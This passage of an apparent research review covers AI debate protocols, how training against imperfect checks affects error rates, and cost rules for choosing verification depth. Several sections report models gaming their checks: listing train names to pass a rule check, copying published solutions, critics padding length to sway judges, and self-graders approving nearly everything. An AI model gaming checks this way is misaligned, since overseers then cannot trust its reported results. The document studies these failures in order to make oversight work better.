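This method needs an opponent who can find the error, but unlike a PCP, it doesn't need a special encoding. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues' wider argument depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat this as something experiments have to test for each kind of problem.

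The judge also needs evidence that the debaters can't fake. In Irving and colleagues' experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Debaters chose which pixels to reveal but could not change them. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. If a debater could misquote Table 3 and the judge had no copy, pointing to the right row would not show the judge which debater was correct.

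### Debaters with limited computing power

If debaters have limited computing power, an honest one might lose because the right reply takes too long to work out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) address this problem with doubly-efficient debate. They prove that the honest debater can win with work that stays manageable as problems grow, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. A person has to answer only a fixed number of questions, however long the argument is. For a long legal contract, for example, a person would have to judge only a few sentences. The results also cover judges who don't always give the same answer to the same question.

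The main requirement is that the debaters can write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, which may be impossible in practice. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach an answer by a short route that people can't follow, while the version they could follow is too long for the system to produce.

Recursive debate expands only the disputed part of an argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for a large pull request. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the calculation, and the reviewer disputes one call to an outside library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge then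 only has to look up the version number.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies efficient protocols in which a single prover, with no opponent, convinces a checker that can consult human judgement.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Recursive debate works only if the opponent can tell which part of the argument to dispute. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

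They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a huge number that is known to be the product of smaller primes. A dishonest debater wants to show that it has no prime factors, picks a number *X*, and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above *X*.

At least one of these claims must be false, because standard tests show that the number is not prime. But an opponent who could reliably tell which claim to dispute could factor RSA-2048, and such numbers are useful in cryptography because they are hard to factor.

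Dishonest debaters can use a similar method on ordinary questions. They pick a claim that would support their answer and has about an even chance of being true, then argue for it without finding out whether it is. After they have done this many times, some of the claims are probably false, but the debaters don't know which.

An honest opponent can then say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest opponent can also say about a correct argument. If the judge examines a few steps, they will all be right in the correct argument and almost certainly all be right in the flawed one too. The judge can therefore only check steps at random, with a chance of about *k*/*n* of finding a single error.

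One possible reply is that the judge could ask how easy a mistake would be to find. An error in the proof behind a standard test for primes would probably be easy to find, so not finding one is some evidence that the proof is right. The same isn't true of the argument about *X*, so Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would cause trouble in practice. They found no comparable clue in the physics debates, where honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps.

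They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random searching could find its flaws. The argument has to be either short enough to search or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many errors. Rewriting a proof as a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) provides this robustness, but arguments in prose don't have it automatically.

Prover-estimator debate, from the 2025 paper, changes who has to find the flaw:

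1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true.
3. Alice chooses a probability that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that smaller claim.

Suppose Alice has written code with a bug that neither she nor Bob can find. Bob can give low probabilities to her claims about the code, and Alice then has to show that one of those probabilities is unreasonable. If she can't, Bob wins without finding the bug.

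The paper proves that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, using about as much computing as she does. An honest Alice can also win, but only if she can break her claim into parts that are solvable and "stable". Stability means that small changes in the probabilities of the parts make little difference to the main claim.

Many correct arguments are not stable. Suppose a claim holds only if 200 independent steps are all correct. If Bob gives each step a probability of 99.5% instead of 100%, the chance that all are correct is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. Alice might be unable to show that 99.5% is too low for any particular step, so she could lose even though every step is correct. Protection against hidden flaws therefore means rejecting some sound arguments, including those that a single wrong step would invalidate. Alice could restructure her argument, for example by adding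 independent evidence for the weaker steps, but the theorem doesn't show that this is always possible.

The main theorem in the first version of this paper was wrong because the definition of stability used conditional probabilities. Three researchers who are now co-authors found the error and fixed it with a definition that uses the separate probability of each claim.

### Does criticism help a weaker judge?

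A checker can sometimes catch an error by reading only part of an argument, but most recent experiments let the judge read the whole answer. They test whether an opponent makes errors easier to notice, not whether the judge can safely skip the rest.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. A strong model proposed an answer and defended it. In debates, a critic using the same model also said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The table compares the judge's verdicts with and without the critic. The score, out of 100, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. "Checked" is the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it tested the answer or the arguments for itself.

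| Debater | Judge | Change in score with a critic | Checked without critic | Checked with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

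In the three successful pairings, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct answers as before. The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking for itself. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised what the critic said instead of checking. Five pairings are too few for a general rule, but before relying on a critic, a developer can measure whether it is better than the judge and whether the judge still checks for itself.

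One critique was enough in the successful pairings, where judges that read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges that read the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming problems, adding a second defender instead of a critic did not close the gap.

A critic can also lose its independence. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI agent that works on open mathematical problems and uses critics to review its proofs. On one problem, a critic that had followed the earlier work accepted seven versions of an incomplete solution, and a fresh critic rejected them all. On another, a critic accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim its references did not support, and human referees later rejected the proof.

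The researchers then gave that faulty proof to GPT-5.5 Pro, which partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It identified how much was missing only after it saw a human-written solution. Directing a judge to the right place is therefore not always enough, because the judge must also correctly assess how serious the problem is.

People seem to benefit from debate, at least on unfamiliar subjects. In experiments reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, before and after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3%. Conversations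 with a single AI adviser, which argued for an assigned side, did not help.

Results for AI judges on the same debates were mixed. When the researchers did not give the judges a prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The judges in these experiments saw only the debaters' words and had no document or program in which to check a disputed point.

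A critic may also learn to persuade the judge instead of finding errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge read only the solutions, it became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones during training. When it also read critiques of up to 150 words, its judgement stayed stable for much longer. In early trials without a word limit, critiques grew longer and longer, and the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The limit prevented this, but it can leave a critic too little space to explain a subtle error.

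## Does training a system to pass a check produce more near-miss errors?

Training a system to pass a check can produce more near-miss errors. Training rewards whatever the check passes, so near misses become more common if they pass about as often as correct work and are easier to produce. They become rarer if correct work passes clearly more often and the system can already produce some of it. Experiments have found both outcomes.

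### The same check on an easy and a hard task

As an invented example, suppose a check passes 90% of correct outputs, 55% of near misses and 1% of gross errors. A system makes 10,000 attempts at an easy task and 10,000 at a hard one.

| | Easy task: produced | Easy task: passed | Hard task: produced | Hard task: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7,000 | 6,300 | 200 | 180 |
| Near miss | 1,000 | 550 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
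| Gross error | 2,000 | 20 | 7,800 | 78 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,870 | 10,000 | 1,358 |

With the same check, near misses make up 8% of passing answers on the easy task and 81% on the hard one. A pass is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when correct answers are rare.

The check's overall recall would not show this. It is 81% on the easy task and 88% on the hard one, which has more gross errors.

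A deeper check helps most on the hard task. If the check passed 5% of near misses instead of 55%, the near-miss share of what passes would fall from 81% to 28%. On the easy task, that share would fall from 8% to just under 1%.

### What happens when training repeats the selection

Developers often train models on mathematics and code using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a checker scores each one. Training then makes answers that scored above the average for that problem more likely, and the others less likely.

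In a simplified version, each kind of output multiplies in proportion to its pass rate. Let *N* and *C* be the starting shares of near misses and correct outputs, and *q* and *p* their pass rates. After *n* rounds, the number of near misses for each correct output is

(*N*/*C*) × (*q*/*p*)ⁿ.

On the hard task this ratio starts at 10 and shrinks by a factor of 0.55/0.90, or about 0.61, in every round:

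| Rounds of training | Correct | Near miss | Gross error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 20% | 78% |
| 1 | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| 2 | 21% | 79% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 54% | 46% | about 0% |
| 10 | 93% | 7% | about 0% |

Near misses increase at first because they replace gross errors, but correct work later outnumbers them. If training stopped after two rounds, the system would make about four times as many near misses and only about a fifth fewer errors overall.

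The later recovery depends on *p* being larger than *q*. If near misses also passed 90% of the time, there would always be ten of them for each correct output, and they would settle at 91% of the total. Recovery also requires some correct outputs for the check to reward. A system that succeeds once in a million attempts and makes 10,000 attempts in training will probably never produce one.

Near misses may also be easier to learn, since an approximate method usually takes less skill than an exact one. Suppose that, when pass rates are equal, each round multiplies the ratio of near misses to correct outputs by *e*. Near misses then gain on correct outputs whenever *eq* is larger than *p*. With equal pass rates and *e* at 1.2, near misses would outnumber correct outputs on the easy task after 11 rounds, despite starting out one-seventh as common.

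*Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses a similar model of natural selection to analyse training. It predicts that wrong answers die out if they pass the check less often than correct ones, and take over if they pass more often.

Applying that rule to a figure measured before training can mislead, because training changes the mix of wrong answers. If near misses on the hard task passed 90% of the time, the check would at first pass 90% of correct answers and only 19% of wrong ones. The system could learn from that large gap, but once it stopped making gross errors, its wrong answers would pass as often as its correct ones and it would stop improving.

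### Training on a check that accepts close answers

Egashira, Vero and colleagues produced this kind of stall in an experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). They trained models to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which comes to 79.637. Some runs used an exact check, and others used a check that accepted any answer within 10% or 100% of the right one. With a 10% tolerance, 85 would pass. The table shows the percentage of new sums that two of the models got exactly right.

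| Check used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Exact | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Exact, but passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers within 100% | 66.9 | 50.8 |

The models still learned a good deal from the loose checks, because getting close to the answer takes some arithmetic. But by about step 50 of 500, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass. All the answers in a group then earned the same reward, so training had almost no basis for favoring one over another. The random errors did much less harm, because a model can't learn to produce answers that trigger them.

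Egashira and colleagues also tried accepting only close answers that were too high, or only those that were too low, along with the right answer. This check passed fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo, probably because it taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Training may even worsen a model that can already get close to the correct answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, got worse during training at every tolerance the researchers tried except the tightest, 0.01%.

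Using the exact check on every tenth step repaired most of the damage. The loose check still passed nearly everything on the other nine steps, so it had little influence and the models learned mainly from the exact check.

Arithmetic suits this experiment because the right answer is always available. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), the check evaluated a rule instead of a number. Models received descriptions of trains, some travelling east and some west, and had to find a rule that separated them, such as "eastbound trains carry a red car". A shallow check tested only whether the proposed rule sorted the given trains correctly. A model could pass it without finding a rule, by listing the eastbound trains by name.

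The deeper check renamed the trains and applied the same rule again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of train names fails. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one with each check. With the shallow check, a gap between how often the model passed and how often it found a real rule opened midway through training and kept growing. With the deeper check, the gap stayed near zero.

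These shortcuts were more common on hard puzzles, as expected from the selection model. The researchers counted 40 in the ten easiest levels and 458 in the ten hardest across the existing models they tested.

### Imperfect checks that did little harm

Other experiments have found that training can tolerate a surprising number of errors in the check. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and deliberately corrupted the test results. With a set probability, they swapped passes and failures for every answer in a group. They redrew these errors at random each time a problem came up in training.

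With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the score without errors. The uncertainty was larger than this difference, and at 20% the true loss could plausibly be almost 3 points. Performance dropped substantially at 40%.

If a share *r* of groups is reversed, the average learning signal is 1 − 2*r* times the original. Reversing 20% of groups therefore leaves 60% of the signal, still in the right direction, and reversing 50% leaves none. Reversing individual test results was more harmful. Reversing 10% of them lowered the final score from 0.884 to 0.852, where 1 is perfect.

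These errors are unlike near misses because they don't favor any particular wrong program for long. A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied weak test suites using real tests instead of artificial errors. Zhang trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 Python tasks. One had to pass the original tests, about three per task, and the other had to pass about 105 extra tests per task instead. Zhang repeated the comparison five times.

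Training with the weak tests made the model look better, raising its average reward by 8.37 percentage points. About 9% of the programs it was rewarded for failed the extra tests. Inspection showed that about half of those programs were wrong, while most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests or time limits. On new problems, the version trained with more tests led by only 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75 on its lead.

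The share of wrong programs among those rewarded also didn't grow over the 400 training steps. Zhang again found no growth in an 800-step follow-up with two other models, although the test for one of them could have missed a moderate rise. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Right and wrong programs that passed earned the same reward, so the reward didn't favour either. This is the case in the selection model where *p* and *q* are equal and near misses are no easier to produce.

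The result is only partly reassuring, because both versions improved by less than 3 points on new problems of the same type, so there was little learning for the weak tests to spoil. The models were also small, the programs short and most of the tests adequate. Before training, Zhang had sampled 16 programs per task to find tasks where the weak tests missed errors. On the 77 tasks flagged this way, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the others.

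Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of imperfect checks in training and concluded that the pattern of a check's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, but errors that a model can learn to trigger can stop or reverse it. This distinction reconciles most of the conflicting results. The evidence is narrow, though, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

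### When the check is another model

LLM judges make more varied mistakes than tests do, and a system trained against a judge can find them. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a judge that predicted the tests' results. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge led to a best score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 achieved with real tests, but training with a 4-billion-parameter judge led to only 0.704. The result for each judge comes from a single run.

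Training against a poor enough judge produces gross errors rather than near misses, because gross errors are then the easiest way to pass. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a model's outputs turned into the phrase "Thought Process:" because the judge accepted it.

In another study, a judge marked medical answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. But for 78% of the questions, other judges working without the list still preferred the original model's answers, so applying the criteria accurately didn't make up for what the list left out.

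The danger is greater when a model learns from marks it gives its own work, because it can raise its reward by marking more generously without improving its answers. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a model trained this way drifted towards approving almost everything, and its score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points over 400 steps.

Giving the judge more evidence can help. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) used several kinds of judge to train models to build web pages. Judges that saw only code or screenshots rewarded longer and longer code. Another judge received recordings of a program clicking, scrolling and typing on the finished page. Training with it gave better test scores and kept code length stable.

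The team also trained a model to fix bugs in real projects, where the tests examined only the finished code. The model often passed by taking shortcuts, such as finding the published solution. The team then added a monitor that read the record of the model's work and penalised shortcuts. The share of tasks solved without a detected shortcut rose from 40% to 61%, and the share solved with one fell from 29% to under 1%. The team used the same monitor for training and for measuring these results, so a solution that used a shortcut the monitor missed would count as clean. But the team kept reviewing the model's new work for unfamiliar shortcuts and updating the monitor to catch them.

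Training with a more accurate checker doesn't always improve results much. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi, a model-based checker was far better than a set of rules at recognising correct mathematical answers, but training with it improved results by only 0.8 points. Such rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers in unexpected formats, and the model being trained can learn to avoid those formats.

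### Code that passes the tests and would still be refused

In March 2026 the evaluation group METR published a study of how reliably passing tests indicates good work in real software. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of reported problems in open-source projects, where a solution counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

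The maintainers would have refused roughly half of the changes that passed, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness. The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers would also have refused about a third of 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted.

The reviewers gave three main kinds of reasons: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to solve the reported problem. The last two count as near misses here. Many of the quality complaints were about style or wordiness, so the result doesn't show that half of the passing changes contained bugs. The reviewers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and the models couldn't respond to comments as a human author would.

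Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes had problems with their main function. This resembles the first round of the selection model, in which near misses replace gross errors. With later Claude models, more of the remaining complaints were about quality. The study didn't vary how the models were trained, so it can't show that training on tests caused these differences. The newest model tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is more than a year old.

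Selection can widen the gap without any training. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built 30 programs, from small file readers to an operating system, and repeatedly revised them against visible tests that each covered one feature. Hidden tests combined the features, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query.

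Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden ones varied widely. Larger programs had larger gaps between visible and hidden test results. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only a fifth of the variation. Further rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which fits the idea that near misses become less common once a model can produce correct work. Newer models also had a much smaller gap between the share of formal statements that compiled and the share that were faithful.

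### Are a better model's mistakes harder to spot?

A stronger model makes fewer errors, but the ones that remain may be harder to find. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that, without access to the right answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. OpenAI's code reviewer also found fewer of the known problems in model-written code than in human-written code.

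*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model's explanation helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. The raters were three small LLMs: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On 40 mathematics problems, they agreed moderately with 19 undergraduates (a kappa of about 0.5).

They sorted answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the rater had judged it correctly without the explanation. Their measure, error verifiability, is the rater's average accuracy across the four groups after it reads the explanation. Guessing would score 0.5. Each group counts equally, so a rater can't score well by accepting every answer from a model that is usually right.

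Training after the initial stage substantially raised the accuracy of two open models, by as much as 56 percentage points on school word problems, but left error verifiability roughly unchanged. One stage, which teaches a model to write responses that people prefer, made some errors harder to catch. Before that stage, reading one model's explanations let the raters catch 72% of the wrong answers they had accepted without an explanation. After it, the share fell to 60%.

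Larger models did not have higher error verifiability, and the most accurate of the seven models tended to have the lowest. This may be partly because a more accurate model's few remaining errors come from harder questions, whose answers are difficult to judge whoever gives them. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of question difficulty from that of persuasive explanations.

Rewriting explanations in a simpler or more structured style didn't reliably help, and neither did making the model sound less certain when its confidence was low. Two remedies worked, and both brought in new information:

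- **For mathematics,** a model compared the answer with several other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the explanation to point out where they disagreed. This raised error verifiability by 2 to 8 points.
- **For factual questions,** a stronger model checked each claim in the explanation and marked the doubtful ones, which raised it by 3 to 9 points.

Comparing attempts did not reliably help on factual questions. Another attempt can often expose an inconsistency in a calculation, but a false statement of fact may look consistent until somebody checks it against another source.

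## How should the depth of a check be chosen?

A check should go one level deeper as long as the expected loss this avoids outweighs the burden it adds, including computing, delay and the time people spend on false alarms.

### The cost rule

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, state such a rule for AI agents that pass work to one another. In simplified form, a deeper check is worth using if

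*K* ≤ *L* × *p* × *G*.

A deeper check is worth using if its extra cost per item is no more than the loss it is expected to prevent. That expected loss is the chance that an item contains an error, times the gain in recall, times the loss from an undetected error. Suppose 2% of items contain an error, the deeper check raises recall from 40% to 60%, and a missed error costs $500. The deeper check then prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.2 × $500, or $2 per item, so it is worth using if it adds no more than $2 per item.

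Anand and Singh's model has no false alarms, but in practice *K* has to include their cost, which is often higher than the cost of computing. *HALLMARK* estimates that checking the details of 1,000 references with one LLM call each costs between $0.17 and $5, depending on the model. Letting the model look things up raises this to as much as $13. If someone who earns $60 an hour needs five minutes to examine each flag, three false alarms cost $15, more than checking all 1,000 references by any of these methods.

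Checking time varies just as widely. The fastest model in *HALLMARK* typically took about 1 second per reference, and the slowest took about 19. Checking 1,000 references one after another would take about 18 minutes with the fastest model and more than five hours with the slowest.

Deeper checks usually take more work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes early checks as catching obvious errors and deeper checks as needing independent recalculation, outside sources or an expert.

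The rule treats the error rate as fixed, which understates the value of checking when later work builds on earlier work. Suppose each step in a long chain introduces a new error with probability *g*, and a check catches a share *R* of the errors that a step inherits. In Anand and Singh's model, the share of faulty outputs settles at

*g* / (*g* + *R* − *gR*).

With *g* at 2%, the long-run share of faulty outputs is 5.3% if the check catches 36.5% of inherited errors and 3.3% if it catches 59.8%. Without a check, every output eventually becomes faulty. Anand and Singh tested the model almost entirely on simulated data, so these figures illustrate how errors build up rather than predict how a real system behaves.

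### Which findings are worth reporting?

A checker also has to decide which of its suspicions to report. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI want their code reviewer to report the findings that maximise

*P*(correct) × *C*(saved) − *C*(human verification) − *P*(incorrect) × *C*(false alarm).

The terms are:

- ***P*(correct)** and ***P*(incorrect)**, the chances that the finding is right and wrong, which add up to 1
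- ***C*(saved)**, the cost that someone avoids by learning about a real error
- ***C*(human verification)**, the cost of looking into the finding, which somebody pays whether or not it is right
- ***C*(false alarm)**, any further damage from a wrong finding, such as an unnecessary change to the code or less trust in the reviewer.

Suppose a real bug would take an hour to deal with later, looking into a finding takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does a further 5 minutes' worth of damage. The finding is worth reporting if its chance of being right is above (10 + 5) / (60 + 5), or 23%. If the bug would take 100 hours to deal with, the threshold falls to 0.25%. A typo in a comment on private research notes may not be worth reporting even if the reviewer is certain about it, because correcting it saves almost nothing.

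The formula applies only to problems that the checker has already noticed. It can't show whether a deeper check would have found more.

### Choosing a citation checker

Verma's recall and false positive rates for wrong-page citations in court opinions allow a worked example of choosing between checks. Suppose 20 of 1,000 citations give the wrong page.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a recall of 36.5% and a false positive rate of 4.1%, so it would catch about 7 of the 20 errors and raise about 47 flags in total. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning had rates of 59.8% and 13.1%, so it would catch about 12 errors and raise about 140 flags. On average, GPT-5.4 would catch 4.7 more errors and raise 93 more flags. Ignoring computing costs, it is the better choice if missing an error is more than about 20 times as bad as having to examine a flag.

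Adding more options changes the answer. The next table includes Verma's stricter prompt, which told the models to check the cited page itself, and having a person examine every citation.

| Check | Errors caught | Flags to examine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.3 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, stricter prompt | 10.3 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4, extended reasoning | 12.0 | 140 |
| GPT-5.4, extended reasoning, stricter prompt | 14.6 | 206 |
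| A person examines every citation | 20 | 1,000 |

The best choice depends on how many times more a missed error costs than examining a flag:

- below about 6 times, no check
- from 6 to 34 times, Opus 4.6 with the stricter prompt
- from 34 to 148 times, GPT-5.4 with the stricter prompt
- above 148 times, a person examining every citation.

Neither model is ever the best choice without the stricter prompt. At a ratio of 25, for example, GPT-5.4 is better than Opus 4.6 when both use the ordinary prompt, but Opus 4.6 with the stricter prompt is better than both. So comparing only neighbouring levels of depth can lead to a poor choice.

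If examining a citation takes ten minutes, 148 times that is about 25 hours. A wrong page in a court filing might take a law firm that long to deal with if it damages the case, but one in an internal memo probably would not. These thresholds assume the person always judges correctly. Someone reading 1,000 citations in a row will miss some errors, which raises the last threshold. Real mistakes may also be easier or harder to detect than Verma's seeded ones.

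### When errors are rarer or more common

The number of errors affects the choice as much as how bad it is to miss one. This table compares Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4, both with the ordinary prompt. The last column shows how many times worse missing an error must be than examining a flag before GPT-5.4 is the better choice.

| Errors in 1,000 citations | Opus 4.6: caught / flags | GPT-5.4: caught / flags | Break-even cost of a missed error |
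|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 / 43 | 3.0 / 133 | 78 |
| 20 | 7.3 / 47 | 12.0 / 140 | 20 |
| 50 | 18.3 / 57 | 29.9 / 154 | 8 |
| 200 | 73.0 / 106 | 119.6 / 224 | 2.5 |

In general, if the more sensitive check adds Δ*R* to recall and Δ*F* to the false positive rate, the break-even cost is

1 + (Δ*F* / Δ*R*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

When errors are rare, nearly all the extra flags are false alarms, so a missed error has to be very costly to justify them.

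*HALLMARK* finds that verifiers rank in the same order by precision whatever the error rate. The precision of Claude Opus 4.7, for example, rises from 2.9% when 0.5% of references are wrong to 71.6% when 30% are, but the weaker verifiers improve too. Ranking by precision is not enough to choose a check, because the most precise one can still miss too many errors when errors are common or serious. The error rate is rarely known in advance, but examining a random sample gives an estimate.

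### Exact tests before models

It makes sense to start with questions that ordinary software can settle exactly, with almost no time or money, such as whether an identifier leads to a record or whether quoted words appear on the cited page. An LLM can then read the source and judge whether it supports the claim. Running a program, repeating a calculation or asking an expert usually takes the most time or money, so those checks come last.

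*On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) recommends this order for diagrams that show which claims in an argument support or attack each other. Its LLM reviewer caught nearly all the structural defects, but it also flagged one in ten correct diagrams and sometimes gave different results for identical input. Exact programs can detect the same defects consistently and far more cheaply. The paper proposes using LLMs only where those programs leave doubt, and people only where neither can decide, but it has not yet tested the full sequence.

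*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes that an exact test's rejection should always override an LLM's approval. This is safe if the test never rejects correct work, but a text search for a quotation may reject an accurate one when the punctuation differs.

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) describes tests that can't raise false alarms. They check mathematical models used to find the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. In an invented example, a model's lowest possible cost rises when a company gets one more truck, which it can leave idle for free. The company could still use its old plan, so the model must be wrong. Passing such a test doesn't prove that the model is right, and these tests can never detect some kinds of error.

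*HALLMARK* measured the effect of layering on 1,119 references, more than half of which contained errors. A rule-based program compared each reference with several databases. It classified 882 itself and sent the other 237 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could look things up. The combined system had a recall of 99.0% and a false positive rate of 3.7%. When Sonnet 4.6 checked every reference and could use the same program, recall was also 99.0%, but the false positive rate was 43.1%.

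The LLM contributed very little to this result. Of the 237 uncertain references, Sonnet 4.6 judged 151 wrong and 2 correct and left 84 undecided. The system flagged all but the 2 judged correct, so flagging all 237 without asking an LLM would have given nearly the same result. The improvement came mainly from not asking the LLM about references that the program could settle. The researchers developed the program alongside the test, so they treat the figures as an upper limit.

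How a program combines its lookups matters too. *HALLMARK* compared rules for searching three databases by title. Flagging a reference if any database lacked it gave a false positive rate of 73%, because each database has gaps. Flagging it only if all three lacked it reduced that rate to 5%, but recall fell from 84% to 25%, since a real title with the wrong authors would pass. The rule-based program also looks for details that contradict the record. On its own, it reached 82% recall with a false positive rate of about 5%.

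An exact test saves money on later layers only if it can approve items as well as reject them. If 2% of citations are wrong and the test rejects all of them, the LLM still has to read the other 98%. The program in *HALLMARK* could approve a reference because a matching record settles whether its details are right. A search for quotations mainly adds recall, because a page can contain the quotation without supporting the claim.

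### Finding a small set of exact checks

Writing exact tests takes work, and it may not be obvious which ones to write. AutoPyVerifier, a system that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) describe in *AutoPyVerifier*, searches for a small set of tests automatically. It starts with answers that someone has already marked right or wrong:

1. An LLM proposes several sets of short Python functions, each of which tests one property of an answer.
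2. The system runs each set on the marked answers and scores how well it separates right from wrong. It subtracts a penalty for every function and adds a bonus for sets that it has seldom tried to improve.
3. An LLM examines the mistakes of the most promising set and proposes changes, such as replacing a weak test.
4. After 20 rounds, the system returns the set that best matches the marks, preferring a smaller set when the scores are close.

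The penalty works much like the cost rule, because the search benefits from an extra test only if it improves the score by more than a fixed amount. The final sets contained only one to six functions. During the search, the tests gradually shifted from checking whether required items were present towards checking whether parts of an answer agreed with each other. This made the checks deeper, since a near miss usually contains all the expected items.

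The search raised the F1 score most, from 30.1 to 85.1 out of 100, for a set that predicted whether GPT-4.1 had correctly completed tasks that involve calling several software functions. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers to the same tasks, the first and final sets both scored 49.7. Across all the tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the change ranged from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 54.4. A set of tests that suits one model's mistakes may therefore need revising when another model does the work.

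The tests also depend partly on an LLM, which extracts details such as the final answer or the equations and passes them to the Python functions. An extraction mistake can make an exact test return the wrong verdict.

### Errors that every layer misses

Suppose two checks each catch 60% of errors. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, and together they would catch 84%. If they missed exactly the same errors, the second check would add nothing. For checks that miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the errors, with a correlation *r* between their misses, the share that both miss is

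*m*₁*m*₂ + *r* √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

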